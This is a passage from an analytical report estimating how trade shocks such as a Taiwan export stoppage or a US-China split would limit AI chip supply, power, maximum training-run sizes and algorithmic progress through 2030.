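| European Union | Much less solar without Chinese panels | Slower, mainly wind and gas | Yes | Slowly, with little gas of its own |
| Japan and South Korea | Very little without imported gas | Slowly | Only if fuel ships keep arriving | Very little |
| Gulf states | Very little if war stops deliveries | Yes, if both blocs still sell to them | Yes | Very little, for lack of factories |

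In a two-bloc split, the United States would lose more solar and battery capacity than anything else. If it lost half of the solar capacity and two thirds of the batteries in its 2026 plan, total additions would fall from 86 GW to about 48 GW, but their average output would fall only from 19 GW to 13 GW, because batteries don't generate power. The loss would be largest in the first two or three years. After that, new turbine, transformer and battery factories could begin to make up for it, though the battery factories would also need a new source of electrode material.

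China would lose access to the best gas turbines, but it gets very little of its electricity from gas. It makes its own solar panels, batteries and transformers, and builds its own coal plants. Its main remaining needs would be copper ore and some uranium, which it could try to buy from countries outside the American bloc.

If Taiwan's exports stopped, the rest of the world would soon have more power than its AI chips could use. By the earlier estimate, the allies would get about 6% of their previous supply of AI chips in the first year. New chips in the United States would need less than 1 GW instead of 14 GW, so developers would probably cancel orders for turbines and transformers.

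National self-sufficiency would be hardest on the American grid. The United States made fewer than 150 large transformers in 2019, and the new factories in North Carolina and Virginia might raise annual output to 250 or 300 by the end of the decade. New data centers totaling 14 GW would need 112 transformers, at eight per gigawatt, and the power plants supplying them could need about as many again. AI companies might be able to buy that many, but utilities would have very few left to replace decades-old transformers.

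## The largest training run each scenario allows

The size of a training run is limited by how many chips a country can gather for it or how many it can power, whichever is smaller. The run sizes below are original calculations based on published estimates of chips and power, so errors in those estimates affect them too.

### From chips to operations

One H100e performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed for 100 days, it completes:

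10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 H100e, and one of 10²⁸ needs 2.9 million. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On these assumptions it would have needed about 145,000 H100e.

These run sizes are cautious estimates because they assume 16-bit arithmetic. Training entirely in 8-bit numbers could double every run size given here, and training for 200 days would double it again. Neither change affects the comparison between countries if both countries make it.

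Newer chips need less power per H100e. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would draw about 30 GW at full load, after multiplying their rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. That is 1.5 kilowatts for each of the roughly 20 million H100e. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is close to that average, with about 700,000 H100e on 1.1 GW. A newer Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the building's overhead, but counts as 2.3 H100e, so it needs only 0.9 kilowatts per H100e.

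If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, new chips will need about 0.45 kilowatts per H100e in 2028 and 0.23 in 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) implies slower progress, projecting that the leading machine of 2030 will perform 2 × 10²² operations per second on 9 gigawatts, or 0.45 kilowatts per H100e. A reasonable compromise is 0.6 kilowatts for chips installed in 2027 and 2028 and 0.4 for those installed in 2029 and 2030. At 0.6 kilowatts, one gigawatt of new data centers would support 1.7 million H100e, enough for a run of 5.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

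### How many chips there are

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Only 12 to 16 million were running, because data centers take one or two quarters to install what they buy.

Two methods give similar estimates of AI chip sales in 2026. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the five largest designers, which was therefore about 4.5 million. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they came to 33 million in 2026. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of 23 million for Nvidia in 2026 by the same share gives 35 million.

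The world had thus bought about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026, or roughly 50 million after subtracting some retired chips. Epoch AI also found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate 20 million H100e would become 52 million. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived.

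If the United States kept its past share of 72%, it would have 36 million of the 50 million. Allied countries might have 5 million, but this is a guess. China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. In 2026, Huawei added nearly 0.9 million, and other Chinese designers, foreign purchases and smuggling added perhaps 0.6 million, which brings China's total to about 3.5 million. This total is especially uncertain because nobody can observe smuggling directly. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would have made up most of China's AI computing power in 2025.

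### What happens when new chips stop arriving

The stock changes from year to year by a simple rule:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − retirement rate) + new chips

Suppose Taiwan's exports stop in January 2027, when the United States and its allies have 41 million H100e. By the earlier estimate, they would make 6% of their previous supply in the first year and 35% in the third. Assuming 17% in the second year and 60% in the fourth, they would make about 2, 6, 12 and 20 million H100e in the four successive years. The percentages are of average output in 2026, not the higher rate at the end of the year, because the first replacement chips would be older and slower. Finished chips already outside Taiwan would add about 3 million in the first weeks.

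The table shows the resulting stock in millions of H100e at the end of each year.

| Chips retired each year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41 | 44 | 48 | 57 | 75 |
| 10% | 41 | 42 | 44 | 51 | 66 |
| 25% | 41 | 36 | 33 | 37 | 48 |
| 10%, and no new chips from anywhere | 41 | 37 | 33 | 30 | 27 |
| 25%, and no new chips from anywhere | 41 | 31 | 23 | 17 | 13 |

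With 10% retirement, the stock of chips barely changes for two years. A laboratory could repeat its largest training run but could not get many more chips for the next one. The number of chips running would keep rising for a few months, because data centers would still be installing those they had bought in late 2026.

The stock shrinks only if retirements exceed new supply. If the allies retire 10% of their stock each year, they would need 4.1 million new H100e a year to hold it steady, about an eighth of what the world made in 2026. At 25%, they would need over 10 million. The last two rows show a wider war that also cuts off South Korean memory.

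The retirement rate is hard to estimate because most of the stock is so new. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its sales totals because it considers their effect small while sales grow so quickly. Retirements would matter much more after sales stopped. The world would lose about 7 million of its 53 million H100e by the end of 2030 if every chip lasted exactly six years, and all of them if every chip lasted exactly four. A constant retirement rate doesn't capture how sudden the losses could be, since more than 60% of the chips date from 2026 alone and would reach any given age at about the same time.

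In a shortage, leading chips would probably stay in use longer than the 3.9 years that has been typical for frontier training. Laboratories usually move to newer chips because those do more work per dollar and per watt, but in a stoppage few newer chips would be available. Owners would also repair servers they would otherwise replace, using parts from broken ones. A rate of 5–10% therefore seems more likely than 25%, but nobody has run a fleet this large for years without replacements.

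### Assumptions for the five scenarios

For comparison, every scenario begins in January 2027, though national self-sufficiency would really take years to arrive. The retirement rate is 10% a year.

Under managed trade, chips would soon stop being the tighter limit in the United States. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on growth in 2026. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. If Nvidia's share of the market and the United States' share of the chips stay the same, American data centers would receive about 110 million H100e from all chipmakers that year.

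Developers would probably not have enough power for 110 million H100e. If they add 20 GW for AI in 2027, 25 in 2028, 30 in 2029 and 35 in 2030, the 2028 addition would support only 42 million new H100e. Part of the chip surplus may be an artifact of measurement, because Epoch AI's Nvidia forecast gives extra weight to fast 4-bit arithmetic. This makes a B300, a late version of Blackwell, worth about 3.4 H100e instead of roughly 2.3. Even if the 110 million is cut by a third to correct for this, the new sites could not power all the chips.

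The other scenarios change these assumptions as follows:

- In the input cut-off, stocks protect production for a year, new AI chips fall by half everywhere in 2028, and supply then recovers. The United States has no surplus chips to fall back on.
- In the two-bloc split, losing Chinese solar panels and batteries reduces new American power for AI by a third. China loses foreign chips, tools and materials.
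- In the Taiwan stoppage, the United States receives most of the allied output described above. China faces the same cut-off as in the split.
- Under national self-sufficiency, the United States makes perhaps 1 million H100e a year, mostly with slower memory because it has so little HBM of its own.

| Scenario | New chips in the US, 2027 to 2030 | Tighter limit in the US | US stock, 2028 and 2030 | New chips in China, 2027 to 2030 | China's stock, 2028 and 2030 |
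|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed trade | 33, 42, 75, 88 | Power | 100, 240 | 3, 4, 6, 12 | 9.5, 25 |
| Input cut-off | 33, 21, 75, 88 | Chips in 2028, then power | 80, 220 | 3, 2, 6, 12 | 7.5, 24 |
| Two-bloc split | 22, 28, 50, 58 | Power | 77, 165 | 0.5, 0.35, 0.4, 0.8 | 3.6, 4.1 |
| Taiwan stoppage | 4, 5, 11, 18 | Chips | 38, 58 | 0.5, 0.35, 0.4, 0.8 | 3.6, 4.1 |
| National self-sufficiency | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Chips | 31, 27 | 0.5, 0.35, 0.4, 0.8 | 3.6, 4.1 |

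All quantities are in millions of H100e. In every row, chips limit China more than power does, because China adds far more power than its chips could use. The figures for China under managed trade include some foreign chips and memory. Their rise by 2030 depends on Chinese memory makers expanding almost as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes.

### What share one run could take

No country would put all its chips into one training run, since most of the chips serve customers or run smaller experiments. xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of 145,000 H100 chips, which was probably under 2% of the American stock in mid-2025.

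Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and used about half for serving users and half for research, including training. Five percent of the American stock was then about 720,000 H100e, or two fifths of OpenAI's total. A leading company could put that much into one run if it postponed nearly all its other research. That would be a large sacrifice, because experiments took more of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 than final training runs did.

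A 20% share, about 2.9 million H100e at the time, would have been more than any laboratory had, so reaching it would probably take a merger or a government order. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used 6.1 million H100e, and a joint project could have reached 20% with about half of that. A forum post that simulates a war, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, assumes that Washington could multiply the leading company's computing power by 2.5 by transferring rivals' chips to it. By Epoch AI's figures, combining the chips of all five laboratories would have given OpenAI 3.5 times the computing power it had.

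The next table gives the largest run in units of 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower number in each cell is for 5% of the stock and the higher one for 20%.

| Scenario | US and allies, 2028 | US alone, 2028 | China alone, 2028 | US and allies, 2030 | US alone, 2030 | China alone, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed trade | 21–83 | 17–69 | 1.6–6.6 | 48–190 | 41–170 | 4.3–17 |
| Input cut-off | 16–66 | 14–55 | 1.3–5.2 | 44–180 | 38–150 | 4.1–16 |
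| Two-bloc split | 16–63 | 13–53 | 0.6–2.5 | 33–130 | 29–110 | 0.7–2.8 |
| Taiwan stoppage | 7.6–30 | 6.6–26 | 0.6–2.5 | 11–46 | 10–40 | 0.7–2.8 |
| National self-sufficiency | Not applicable | 5.4–21 | 0.6–2.5 | Not applicable | 4.7–19 | 0.7–2.8 |

A "US alone" training run uses only chips located in the United States, wherever they were made. The allied figures assume that computing capacity in allied countries' data centers grows from 5 million H100e to about 38 million by 2030 under managed trade, and more slowly in the other scenarios.

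Even the smallest number in the table, 6 × 10²⁶ for China, is slightly larger than Grok 4's training run, the largest known so far, so none of the scenarios would prevent either country from repeating a run of that size. A Taiwan stoppage would, however, slow the growth of American runs. The largest American run would be a little over a third of what managed trade would allow in 2028, and about a quarter in 2030.

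A laboratory could also keep enlarging its training runs for a while after the stock of chips stopped growing. Using 20% of the American stock instead of 1.7% would make a run almost 12 times as large. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so this would cover roughly 18 months of normal growth. Customers would lose the chips that had been used to answer their questions.

The size of China's largest training run would depend more on its chips from earlier years than on new production. If Huawei could still import tools, it could make about 1 million H100e with Chinese memory in 2028, and a run using 20% of them would reach 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a full split, annual output would be well below 1 million, but the same share of China's stock of 3.6 million H100e would still allow 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Many of those are Nvidia chips from before the split, so China would come to depend on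 hardware it could not replace or easily repair.

The scenarios rank differently if the gap between the two countries matters more than their absolute capacity. The United States had about ten times as many AI chips as China in late 2026. By 2030, the ratio would still be about ten under managed trade, but would rise to 40 after a two-bloc split. National self-sufficiency would reduce it to less than seven, mainly because the United States would lose foreign supplies that China was already learning to do without.

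Some of these results are much more certain than others. The American figures under managed trade depend heavily on how much power developers add. The 2028 stock would be 65 million H100e instead of 100 million if they added only half as much as assumed, and about 185 million if power were not a constraint. For China after a split, the main uncertainty is whether the Netherlands and Japan fully join. If they kept selling China tools and chemicals, its stock could reach 5 million H100e in 2028 and 16 million in 2030, and its largest training run in 2030 could be around 10²⁸ FLOP.

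### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's run, as large a jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second. It assumed that trade would continue much as before.

In the table, the managed trade and input cut-off scenarios both allow a training run of close to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but only if the run uses 20% of the chips in the United States and allied countries. With 8-bit arithmetic, 10% would be enough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects a leading machine that would use 2 million chips and cost $200 billion. It would complete about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, so it would need most of a year to match the forecast.

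If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, they would reach 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2028 and 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in mid-2030. Under managed trade, all the chips in the United States and its allies, devoted to a single run for 100 days, would provide only about 10³⁰ FLOP. Training runs would therefore probably grow more slowly before 2030 even without a trade shock.

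Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, their combined share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if spending on AI hardware and data centers, already approaching $1 trillion a year, more than doubled annually. A trade shock would bring them to that point sooner.

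### One run across several sites

A run can use 20% of a country's chips only if those chips can work together, and no single building holds that many. The largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, was due to reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is enough for 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, enough for 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time. This is less than the American figure for a 5% share under managed trade, so even a company's run could need more chips than the largest site has.

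China would have to combine sites much sooner. Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, so it could complete a training run of about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on its own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. A Chinese run that used 20% of the stock in 2028 would need five or six data centers the size of Zhangbei's.

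The usual way to train one model across several sites is to give each site a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. Each site computes corrections to the parameters, then the sites exchange these corrections and apply the average to every copy before the next step. If a model has a trillion parameters and each correction takes two bytes, a site must send about 16 trillion bits per exchange. That would take 16 milliseconds over a link that carries a petabit (10¹⁵ bits) per second, which is a negligible delay, but about three days over a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits per second.

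That difference is why developers can practically join a few large sites but not millions of private computers. Developers who train over the ordinary internet use methods that exchange far less data, and their runs are growing about 20-fold a year. Epoch AI still thinks they are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade to train a frontier model.

Companies have already trained single models across multiple large sites. Google DeepMind has used several data center campuses for one model, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart at over 96% of the normal speed, according to the website AIgazine. Training across ten sites is harder than across two. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a plausible design for a 10 GW run over a dozen sites spread across thousands of kilometers,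 but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

If chip supplies from Taiwan stopped, developers would have buildings and power for chips that never arrived, so they could move chips from older data centers into one large site instead of linking the old ones. Filling Meta's Hyperion site this way would take about a tenth of the American stock of AI chips in 2028. Meta would still have to persuade or pay other companies to give up most of those chips, since it owned only about 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

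### Weaker and mixed chips

The calculations treat every H100e as equally useful, which is roughly fair for American chips. Epoch AI considers the conversion to H100e most accurate for training, which usually depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth. The assumption is less fair for Chinese chips, mainly because of their software.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek may have had plenty of operations per second on paper, but a long run also needs software that keeps thousands of chips synchronized and recovers when some fail.

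China's position probably won't stay as weak as that failure suggests. *The Fab visualizations* quotes a later statement by DeepSeek that it had tested one of the methods behind its V4 model on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The method divides a model's specialized parts among many chips. Showing that it works on Ascend is an advance, though far short of training a frontier model on Ascend from start to finish. Epoch AI also expects that Chinese laboratories' need for domestic chips will push them to find and fix faults in Huawei's software.

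If Chinese software ran chips at 25% of their peak speed instead of 40%, the largest Chinese run in 2028 after a two-bloc split would fall from 2.5 × 10²⁷ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Mixing chips of different speeds could reduce it further. If a developer combined 100,000 H100s with 100,000 Chinese chips half as fast, the pool would count as 150,000 H100e. But if every chip got the same amount of work, the H100s would be idle half the time and the pool would perform like 100,000 H100s. Giving the faster chips more work would recover most of the loss, if the software can divide the work unevenly and each chip has enough memory for its share.

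A training run on weaker chips also has more chip failures, because it needs more chips. China's 20% share in 2028 is about 720,000 H100e, which would require 1.4 million Ascend 950s or about 310,000 Blackwells. If each chip failed once in ten years, a run on Ascends would lose a chip about every four minutes, compared with every 17 minutes on Blackwells. After a failure, the developer normally restarts from the last saved copy of the model. If restarting stopped the whole run for more than four minutes, the Ascend run would make almost no progress. It would need software that replaces a failed chip while the others keep working.

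## Whether less hardware means slower AI progress

A country with enough chips for a training run of 10²⁸ operations may never carry one out. Laboratories have recently trained some of their best models with far less computation, and they use most of their chips for other work. A trade shock could therefore slow AI progress less than the loss of hardware suggests. It could also slow progress more if laboratories can no longer run the experiments that make training efficient, or if they lose the money that pays for chips.

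### Frontier models from smaller runs

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These models include some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their size had typically been too high. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

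The smallest training run in the earlier table of scenarios, for China after a two-bloc split, is 6 × 10²⁶ operations. So in all five scenarios, both the United States and China would have enough chips for a run as large as those used to train most Claude models. China would still need Anthropic's methods, or equally good ones, to get the same result.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that the compute count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. But a reply to that forum post points out that the claim covers only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so its figures may not hold for other companies. The compute for one run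 also excludes all the experiments that came before it.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that methods have improved quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models, before any reinforcement learning, predicted text they had not seen. The prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The world's AI computing capacity did not start growing seven times as fast, so more hardware is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though OpenAI may have put a larger share of its chips into this stage of training. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so some of the improvement may be specific to programming.

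### Sixfold a year, give or take a lot

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast training becomes more efficient. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks. In their statistical model, a score depends on the gap between the AI model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which makes it possible to compare two AI models that never took the same test. They then assumed that:

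capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods. On average, k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

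Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year in total. By these estimates, slightly more than half of that gain would have continued if training runs had stayed the same size.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations imply efficiency gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while the third implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

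Even so, the estimate can be used to convert lost hardware into lost time. In a Taiwan stoppage, the largest American training run in 2030 would be about a quarter of the size it would be under managed trade. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, better methods would make up the difference in about nine months. It would take 15 months at threefold a year and almost three and a half years at 1.5-fold. But these figures hold only if researchers keep finding improvements at the same rate with far fewer chips than they planned for.

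### Do better algorithms need more chips?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers would not keep up the old rate. They measure progress by the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves through experiments that also need chips. Over time, this gives:

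growth of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of computing power for experiments

The parameter λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If computing power for training and experiments grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

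A Taiwan stoppage would be harsher, because the American stock of chips would hardly grow for two years. The table uses the same model to show the cumulative improvement in efficiency if computing power for experiments stopped growing altogether, for two values of β. It starts from Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that efficiency has been improving about 3.5-fold a year.

| Years after the stop | Experiments keep growing | No growth, β = 1 | No growth, β = 0.5 |
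|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5× | 2.3× | 2.6× |
| 2 | 12× | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| 3 | 43× | 4.8× | 8.3× |

Without additional chips, progress would continue, but each year would add less than the one before. In the β = 1 column, two such years produce as much improvement as one normal year. A long stoppage would therefore do disproportionately more harm than a short one.

The model is probably too pessimistic, because it treats chips as the only input to research and leaves out human and AI researchers. The evidence for it is also thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of its predictions on two families of AI models, and the fit was good but not decisive. Chips and capabilities both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so there is no historical example of what happens when only one of them slows.

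Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some improvements raise efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones, which is another reason to think that efficiency depends on hardware. Earlier research had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small language model, measured how much more computation it then needed, and found that most of the improvements had saved less than half of the computation.

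By contrast, transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs, the older type, at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. By extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and to a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both changes help more as training runs grow. If future improvements work the same way, a laboratory whose runs stop growing will gain less from each new idea. But the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1, so the results for large models depend on a very long extrapolation.

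A separate experiment also found modest gains at small scale. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. In runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer model designs 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below sixfold. The difference may be partly because the benchmarks were fairly easy and the experiment left out reinforcement learning.

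In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) accepts that scale-dependent algorithms would slow progress on a fixed stock of chips, but expects the effect to be small. If a company measures its efficiency every few months, its runs hardly grow between measurements, so little of the measured gain comes from larger scale. Davidson is guessing that companies measure efficiency this way and has asked them to publish the data.

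Researchers can also replace some of the missing experiments with more careful thought. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that allows for this:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Halving computing power without changing the amount of labor would slow progress by 27%. A laboratory could make up for that with 76% more labor. It could hardly hire that many good researchers in a crisis, and if it used AI agents instead, they would need chips too. If a chip shortage halved both the agents' work and the experiments, progress would halve.

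*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI deliberately by limiting work on new capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power. That work takes 64% in their illustrative company, so the limit would remove about three quarters of it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, though they have little confidence in the details. A trade shock of similar size might cause a similar delay.

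These estimates suggest that losing hardware would at first slow AI progress less than proportionally, but would slow it more the longer the shortage lasted. They don't support a precise estimate of the delay in years.

### Protecting one large run

A shortage would affect some uses of chips more than others, because laboratories can choose what to cut. Epoch AI found in 2026 that final training runs accounted for less than 30% of spending on research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the rest going to experiments and other development work. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending, because they keep their chips busy while experiments leave them idle between jobs.

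MiniMax and Z.ai can learn from other companies' published work, but Epoch AI notes that they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. After a two-bloc split, Chinese laboratories would have fewer chips for experiments and perhaps less access to foreign research.

Suppose an American laboratory planned to have a million H100e in 2028, half to serve customers, 10% for its largest training run and 40% for experiments. After a Taiwan stoppage, the American stock would be 38% of what it would be under managed trade. If the laboratory's share of that stock stayed the same, it would have 380,000. The table shows three ways to divide them, in thousands of H100e.

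| Use | Original plan | Equal cuts | Run protected, other uses cut equally | Run protected, experiments cut first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 500 | 190 | 156 | 280 |
| Largest training run | 100 | 38 | 100 | 100 |
| Experiments | 400 | 152 | 124 | 0 |

The laboratory could make its planned run in full despite losing 62% of its expected chips, so an outsider who tracked only the largest runs would see no change. But if the laboratory cut its other uses of chips by equal proportions, experiments would fall by 69%. Tadepalli's formula implies that this would slow software progress by about 41% with the same researchers, and the next run would have fewer new ideas to draw on.

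Such a laboratory might also get more than its usual share of chips. According to Epoch AI, the five leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so a rich one could outbid some other users. A government could also order cloud companies to reserve chips for one national project.

Serving customers would compete with research for the same chips. Customer demand has been growing, and so has the capacity to meet it. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines chip sales with measured performance and finds that capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Newer chips probably explain much of the difference, so it would shrink if deliveries stopped. Laboratories could still find more efficient ways to run their models on old chips and use the chips this freed for research.

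### Money for chips and data centers

Cutting off customers would cost a laboratory revenue, and the leading laboratories have depended on investors even in good times. Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. At that level, outside money would have to cover more than half of its $9.7 billion in expenses. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure alone in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, by Epoch AI's count.

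A chip shortage would limit laboratories' revenue by leaving them no new chips to serve more customers, but it would also let them charge existing customers more. Chip rents would rise, which would benefit companies that own chips and raise costs for those that rent them, such as Anthropic, which rents some of its capacity from SpaceX. If the shock also caused a deep recession, many customers would cut spending, and higher prices would be harder to sustain.

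Stock and bond markets would probably react within days, long before data centers ran short of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to go public as soon as 2026, and a fall in technology shares would reduce how much AI laboratories could raise from such offerings. Large cloud companies are better protected because they can pay for much of their construction with income from their existing businesses. Smaller cloud companies, some of which already have weak finances, would be more likely to cancel projects.

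Gulf investors matter more to AI laboratories than to the industry as a whole. Their AI investments reportedly total $300 billion, and the sovereign wealth funds of four Gulf states hold over $5 trillion, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked memo that the region had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and decided to seek some of it despite moral reservations. The Hormuz closure cut the oil income that supplies these funds. In March 2026, however, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they did not plan to change their investment strategies. Funds that were optimistic about AI could also sell other assets to keep investing. The Gulf produces only about 2% of the world's economic output, and Epoch AI expects the cash flows of the big technology companies and the global bond market to matter much more than Gulf money.

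If funding and chip supply both fell, the larger shortfall would limit how many chips a laboratory could buy. A laboratory that could afford 30% fewer chips than planned, in a market that could supply 60% fewer, would get 60% fewer, not 90% fewer. In a Taiwan stoppage, weak funding would therefore do harm mainly by delaying the factories needed for recovery. Under managed trade, or after a short input cut-off, chips would be available, and a financial crisis could become the main limit on what laboratories buy.

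### How forecasters treat trade shocks

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. It multiplies the probabilities of ten necessary steps, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding. It gives a massive expansion of chips and power a 46% chance, avoiding derailment by war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, 70%, and avoiding a severe depression 95%. The product of all ten is 0.4%.

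Trade shocks account for only a small part of that pessimism. The probabilities of the three steps above multiply to about 31%, so treating all three as certain would raise the final estimate only to 1.3%. The lowest estimate for any step, 16%, was for making AI cheap enough to run.

Critics call this way of reaching a low number the multiple-stage fallacy, a term from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. One of his examples is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying six stages at roughly 50% each. People who multiply many stages tend to set the later probabilities too low, because they find it hard to imagine that all the earlier stages have succeeded. They also tend to leave out other routes to the same result.

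Both objections apply to the step for chips and power. If AI could already do most jobs cheaply, companies and governments would have strong reasons to build more of both, so 46% looks low. More efficient algorithms could also reduce how many chips the world needed. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did make their estimates conditional, and a forecast that ignored war would be worse. A more specific problem is that they treated war as something that either derails AI by 2043 or doesn't. If a war in 2027 stopped Taiwan's exports and chip supply took five to eight years to recover, there could still be most of a decade left before 2043.

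Many other forecasts leave such shocks out. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that they usually assume any conflict with China would be about AI. In one scenario the post describes, China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, after American cyberattacks on its AI projects. According to the post, China could easily attack for older reasons, before either government takes advanced AI seriously. On this view, forecasters may reasonably exclude war from a model, but they should say so and estimate how likely war is.

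The argument depends on advanced AI being some years away. When it was written, some members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected superintelligent AI in the 2030s. Its author conceded that anyone confident of an earlier date should give the argument less weight.

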